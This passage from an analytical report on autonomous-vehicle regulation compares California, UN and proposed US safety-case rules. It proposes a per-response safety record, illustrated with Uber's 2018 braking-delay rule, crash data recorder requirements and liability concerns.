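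The description has to address five areas, including functional safety, which concerns components that fail, and the safety of the intended function, which concerns systems that work as designed and still cause harm. Unintended responses mostly belong in the second area. For example, Uber's system had no faults when its car hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (January 2026 text) defines a safety case as an argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last phrase would cover a car that hits someone and then drags them, as Cruise's did. The definition does not mention unavoidable collisions, but a company that ignored them would struggle to show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk of death.

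California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single standard covers the safety of driving systems, so manufacturers must state which standards and methods they used. They describe how their evidence supports the argument but do not have to submit all the evidence, because it may be very technical and bulky. This keeps applications readable, but a summary can easily omit a rule that rarely takes effect, such as a one-second braking delay, and a reviewer would be unlikely to ask about it.

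Sidley quotes the January 2026 draft of the UN's new rules as requiring that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's software would have broken this requirement, because it was designed not to brake hard when braking could only soften the impact. But the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, so developers would have to decide how hard a car must brake. The requirement also does not specify whose injuries count when a manoeuvre protects a pedestrian and endangers a passenger.

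GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, draft Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Those countries will have adopted it unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027, according to the United Nations notice. The United States belongs to a separate agreement that lets each country decide what to put into its own law. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not adopt the UN text.

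The European Commission (2022) has already set specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in the EU. As in other areas of vehicle safety, European authorities test and approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Two bills in Congress would keep the American approach. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to certify their systems against a safety case. It passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February and was waiting for the full committee at the start of May, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). A larger transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would do something similar for driverless trucks. It cleared a House committee 62 to 2 on 22 May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). FreightWaves' *BUILD America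 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that nothing would change on the road until the Department of Transportation wrote a standard, which it would have two years to do.

| Rules | Latest known status | Who judges the safety case | What bears on unavoidable collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's deployment rules | Final (April 2026) | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | No unreasonable risk of causing or worsening an injury |
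| UN rules | Adopted by the forum (June 2026); objections possible until January 2027 | National authorities, which may demand audits or more tests | The car must aim to reduce severity |
| SELF DRIVE Act | In committee (May 2026) | The manufacturer certifies itself | Crash avoidance and the handling of pedestrians and cyclists |
| BUILD America 250 Act (trucks) | Through committee (May 2026) | The manufacturer certifies to the Department of Transportation | A hazard analysis and a list of competencies |

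The entry for the SELF DRIVE Act is based on a January draft described in FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026). Crash avoidance may not include what a car does once avoidance has failed. A thorough hazard analysis could cover that, but a manufacturer could also end its analysis at the point where the car can no longer prevent the crash.

The NTSB wanted regulators to require and evaluate companies' assessments. California's rules do both. Self-certification might require an assessment without having a regulator evaluate it, and a company that has overlooked a rule in its own software is unlikely to notice it when certifying itself.

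### A record for one response

A safety case covers a whole driving system, so a single response can be easy to overlook. A developer could add a short entry for each important response, with the eight fields in the table below. The example entry describes Uber's braking rule as of early 2018.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | An obstacle is in the car's path. Avoiding it would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that builds up faster than 5 m/s³. |
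| What the car does | It holds back its braking for one second without alerting the operator. If braking within the limits could then prevent the collision, it brakes as hard as they allow. Otherwise it sounds an alert and slows gradually. |
| Rule that causes this | Action suppression, combined with a rule against hard braking when a collision is unavoidable. |
| The rule's original purpose | To prevent violent braking for hazards that do not exist. |
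| Test evidence | *Needed:* impact speeds for a range of recognition distances, with an operator who responds and one who does not. |
| Known differences between road users | The software does not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It may recognise the danger to them later, so this rule is more likely to apply to them. |
| Accepted by | *Needed:* a named person with responsibility for safety. |
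| Reopen if | Anyone changes the delay, the braking limits, the classification of objects or the prediction of their paths. |

The test evidence and acceptance fields contain what a reviewer should have asked for. Uber's test division had no safety manager, so it might have been difficult to decide whose name to enter in the acceptance field.

A reviewer with a calculator could have found a serious problem in the second field. At 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, the rule applies to a stationary obstacle that the software recognises less than 39.5 metres away. The car covers 19.3 metres during the silent second, which leaves at most 20.2 metres when the alert sounds:

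20.2 / 19.3 ≈ 1.05 seconds

The operator therefore gets about one second of warning at best, and less than half a second at 25 mph. Exponent, the consultancy that investigated the San Francisco crash, allowed drivers 2 to 3 seconds just to react to an unexpected hazard at night. The alert would hardly help an operator who was looking away, and an operator already watching the road would not need it.

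The obvious remedy would have been to sound the alert at the start of the delay, which would have roughly doubled the warning. Uber's reason for delaying the brakes does not apply to a sound, since a false alert does not throw anyone forward or cause a rear-end collision. Operators might learn to ignore frequent false alerts, and two seconds of warning might still have been too short. But the change would have required very little, and in Tempe the alert would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2.

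That answer suggests a ninth field for whatever the response relies on. If Uber had also written entries for switching off Volvo's emergency braking and for removing the second operator, the same person would have appeared in this field in all three entries. The NTSB similarly said of test cars that a developmental system is expected to fail sometimes, so the danger from its limitations depends on the safeguards around it.

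The last field also needs to cover more than software. Uber's switch from two operators to one in autumn 2017 made its braking rule more dangerous without requiring any change to the braking code. The entry should therefore be reopened after a change to anything the response relies on, including staffing, training and the roads where the cars drive.

A reviewer in 2017 could have done the warning-time calculation before anyone was hurt, because it uses only Uber's own limits and a typical speed. However, the reviewer would have had many other rules to read, and it is easier to pick out the right one after a fatal crash.

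### Data to check the record after a crash

An entry describes what a developer believes the car will do. After a crash, investigators need enough data to see whether the car behaved as described and which rule caused its behaviour.

California's rules define a data recorder that stores technical data on the status and operation of the car's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. That would cover the whole sequence in Tempe, where radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But in San Francisco, the car started to pull over 1.83 seconds after it hit the woman and did not stop until 7 seconds later. A recorder that kept only the 30 seconds before the collision would have missed the dragging. Investigators could reconstruct the car's second movement because Cruise had kept much more data.

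Sensor data are also not enough to explain a decision. To check an entry, investigators would need:

- the objects the software detected, with their positions, classifications and predicted paths
- the candidate paths, their scores and the rule that eliminated each rejected path
- which part of the software was in control, such as the main planner or the fallback
- the time of each steering and braking command, and the time when the car responded
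- any alerts or messages to an operator or remote staff, and their replies
- the software version and the value of every limit in force

The fourth item would have helped in Tempe, where the NTSB could not determine whether the car's emergency slowdown had begun before the operator took over.

Most of this takes up little space. If a planner scores 15 candidate paths ten times a second, a one-minute record contains 9,000 candidates. If each needs 100 numbers of 4 bytes, the record takes up 3.6 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. Raw camera and lidar data take up far more space, but a car only has to keep them permanently when something goes wrong.

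The car should store the software's decision as well as the sensor data. Rerunning the software later on the stored data is useful, especially for a learned planner, whose reasons are hard to read from a list of scores. But in some systems the order in which modules finish can change the choice, so a rerun may not reproduce the original decision.

Investigators must also be able to read the data. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to make recordings retrievable in standard formats through an electronic interface, and to supply the information needed to interpret them. When the draft went forward in early 2026, the UN working party still had to settle technical details of data collection, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

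### Whether a written choice invites lawsuits

A company's lawyers might well advise against keeping such a record. If a car killed someone, the family's lawyer could show a jury an entry in which a named manager had accepted that the car might hit a pedestrian at nearly full speed. Without the entry, the company could more easily present the death as an accident nobody had foreseen.

The entry does not make the choice any more premeditated, because engineers wrote the rule long before the crash whether or not the response is recorded. But it proves what the company knew, which could hurt the company in court. The worry is therefore reasonable, and is probably partly why manufacturers' public statements are vague.

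A company without a record may be unable to show that it took care. Uber could hardly have claimed that operator inattention was unforeseeable after catching 18 operators with their phones. An entry that gives test results, a comparison with the alternatives and a good reason for the rule could be a company's best defence. NHTSA said in 2016 that companies might want to record data that could prove a car's actions had promoted safety when it had to break a traffic law to avoid a hazard.

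A careful company would still be at a disadvantage if its competitors wrote nothing down, which is a good argument for requiring all of them to keep the record. Legislators could also limit the record's use in court. American law already bars NTSB accident reports from being used as evidence in civil suits for damages, partly so that investigators can concentrate on finding facts.

The comparison is limited because the NTSB is independent, whereas a company would be writing about itself. If the law shielded everything in the record, a company could put damaging facts there to keep them from victims. A narrower protection might cover the written assessment but leave the code, test results and crash data available to a court. Even that would make some claims harder to prove, so it would be worth granting only if it led companies to write noticeably franker entries.

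Congress has so far avoided the question. FreightWaves notes that the truck bill makes manufacturers responsible for the driving task in the most automated trucks but leaves the rules on liability as they are.

Fear of lawsuits could also lead to useless entries, such as "the vehicle responds appropriately to the hazard". A regulator could reject any entry that doesn't give a speed, a braking rate and a delay, since a tester would check those figures.

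### Situations that nobody listed

Another objection is that no list can cover every possible emergency, which is true. Regulators' own lists have gaps too. The item on behaviour after a crash in NHTSA's 2016 policy dealt with not driving with damaged sensors and with returning a car to service. It did not mention the first few seconds after the crash, when someone may be under the car.

Organising the record by rule is more practical. The constructed car's 300 test scenes contain 39 boundaries where its response changes, but only a handful of rules and physical limits cause them. One entry for each of those rules would cover most of the map. Every car also needs an entry for its fallback, because the fallback takes over in many of the situations nobody thought of.

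The San Francisco crash shows how this could work. Nobody at Cruise could have been expected to list a case in which another car throws a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. But the entry for the rule to pull over after a side impact would have included the field on differences between road users. To fill it in, someone would have had to ask what happens if the car has hit a pedestrian instead of a van, and where that pedestrian might be lying.

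The record would still have some gaps, and companies have to add to it as they find them. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them and use the results to update their analysis of hazards. California likewise expects manufacturers to refine a safety case throughout a system's life. A near miss could therefore lead to a new entry before the same rule leads to an injury.

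Learned planners fit this format less well because there may be no rule to put in the third field. The developer can still describe a group of scenes, what the car did in them and which version of the network was driving. Such an entry is weaker evidence of how the car would behave in scenes that fall between those tested, and the developer has to reopen it each time the network is retrained.
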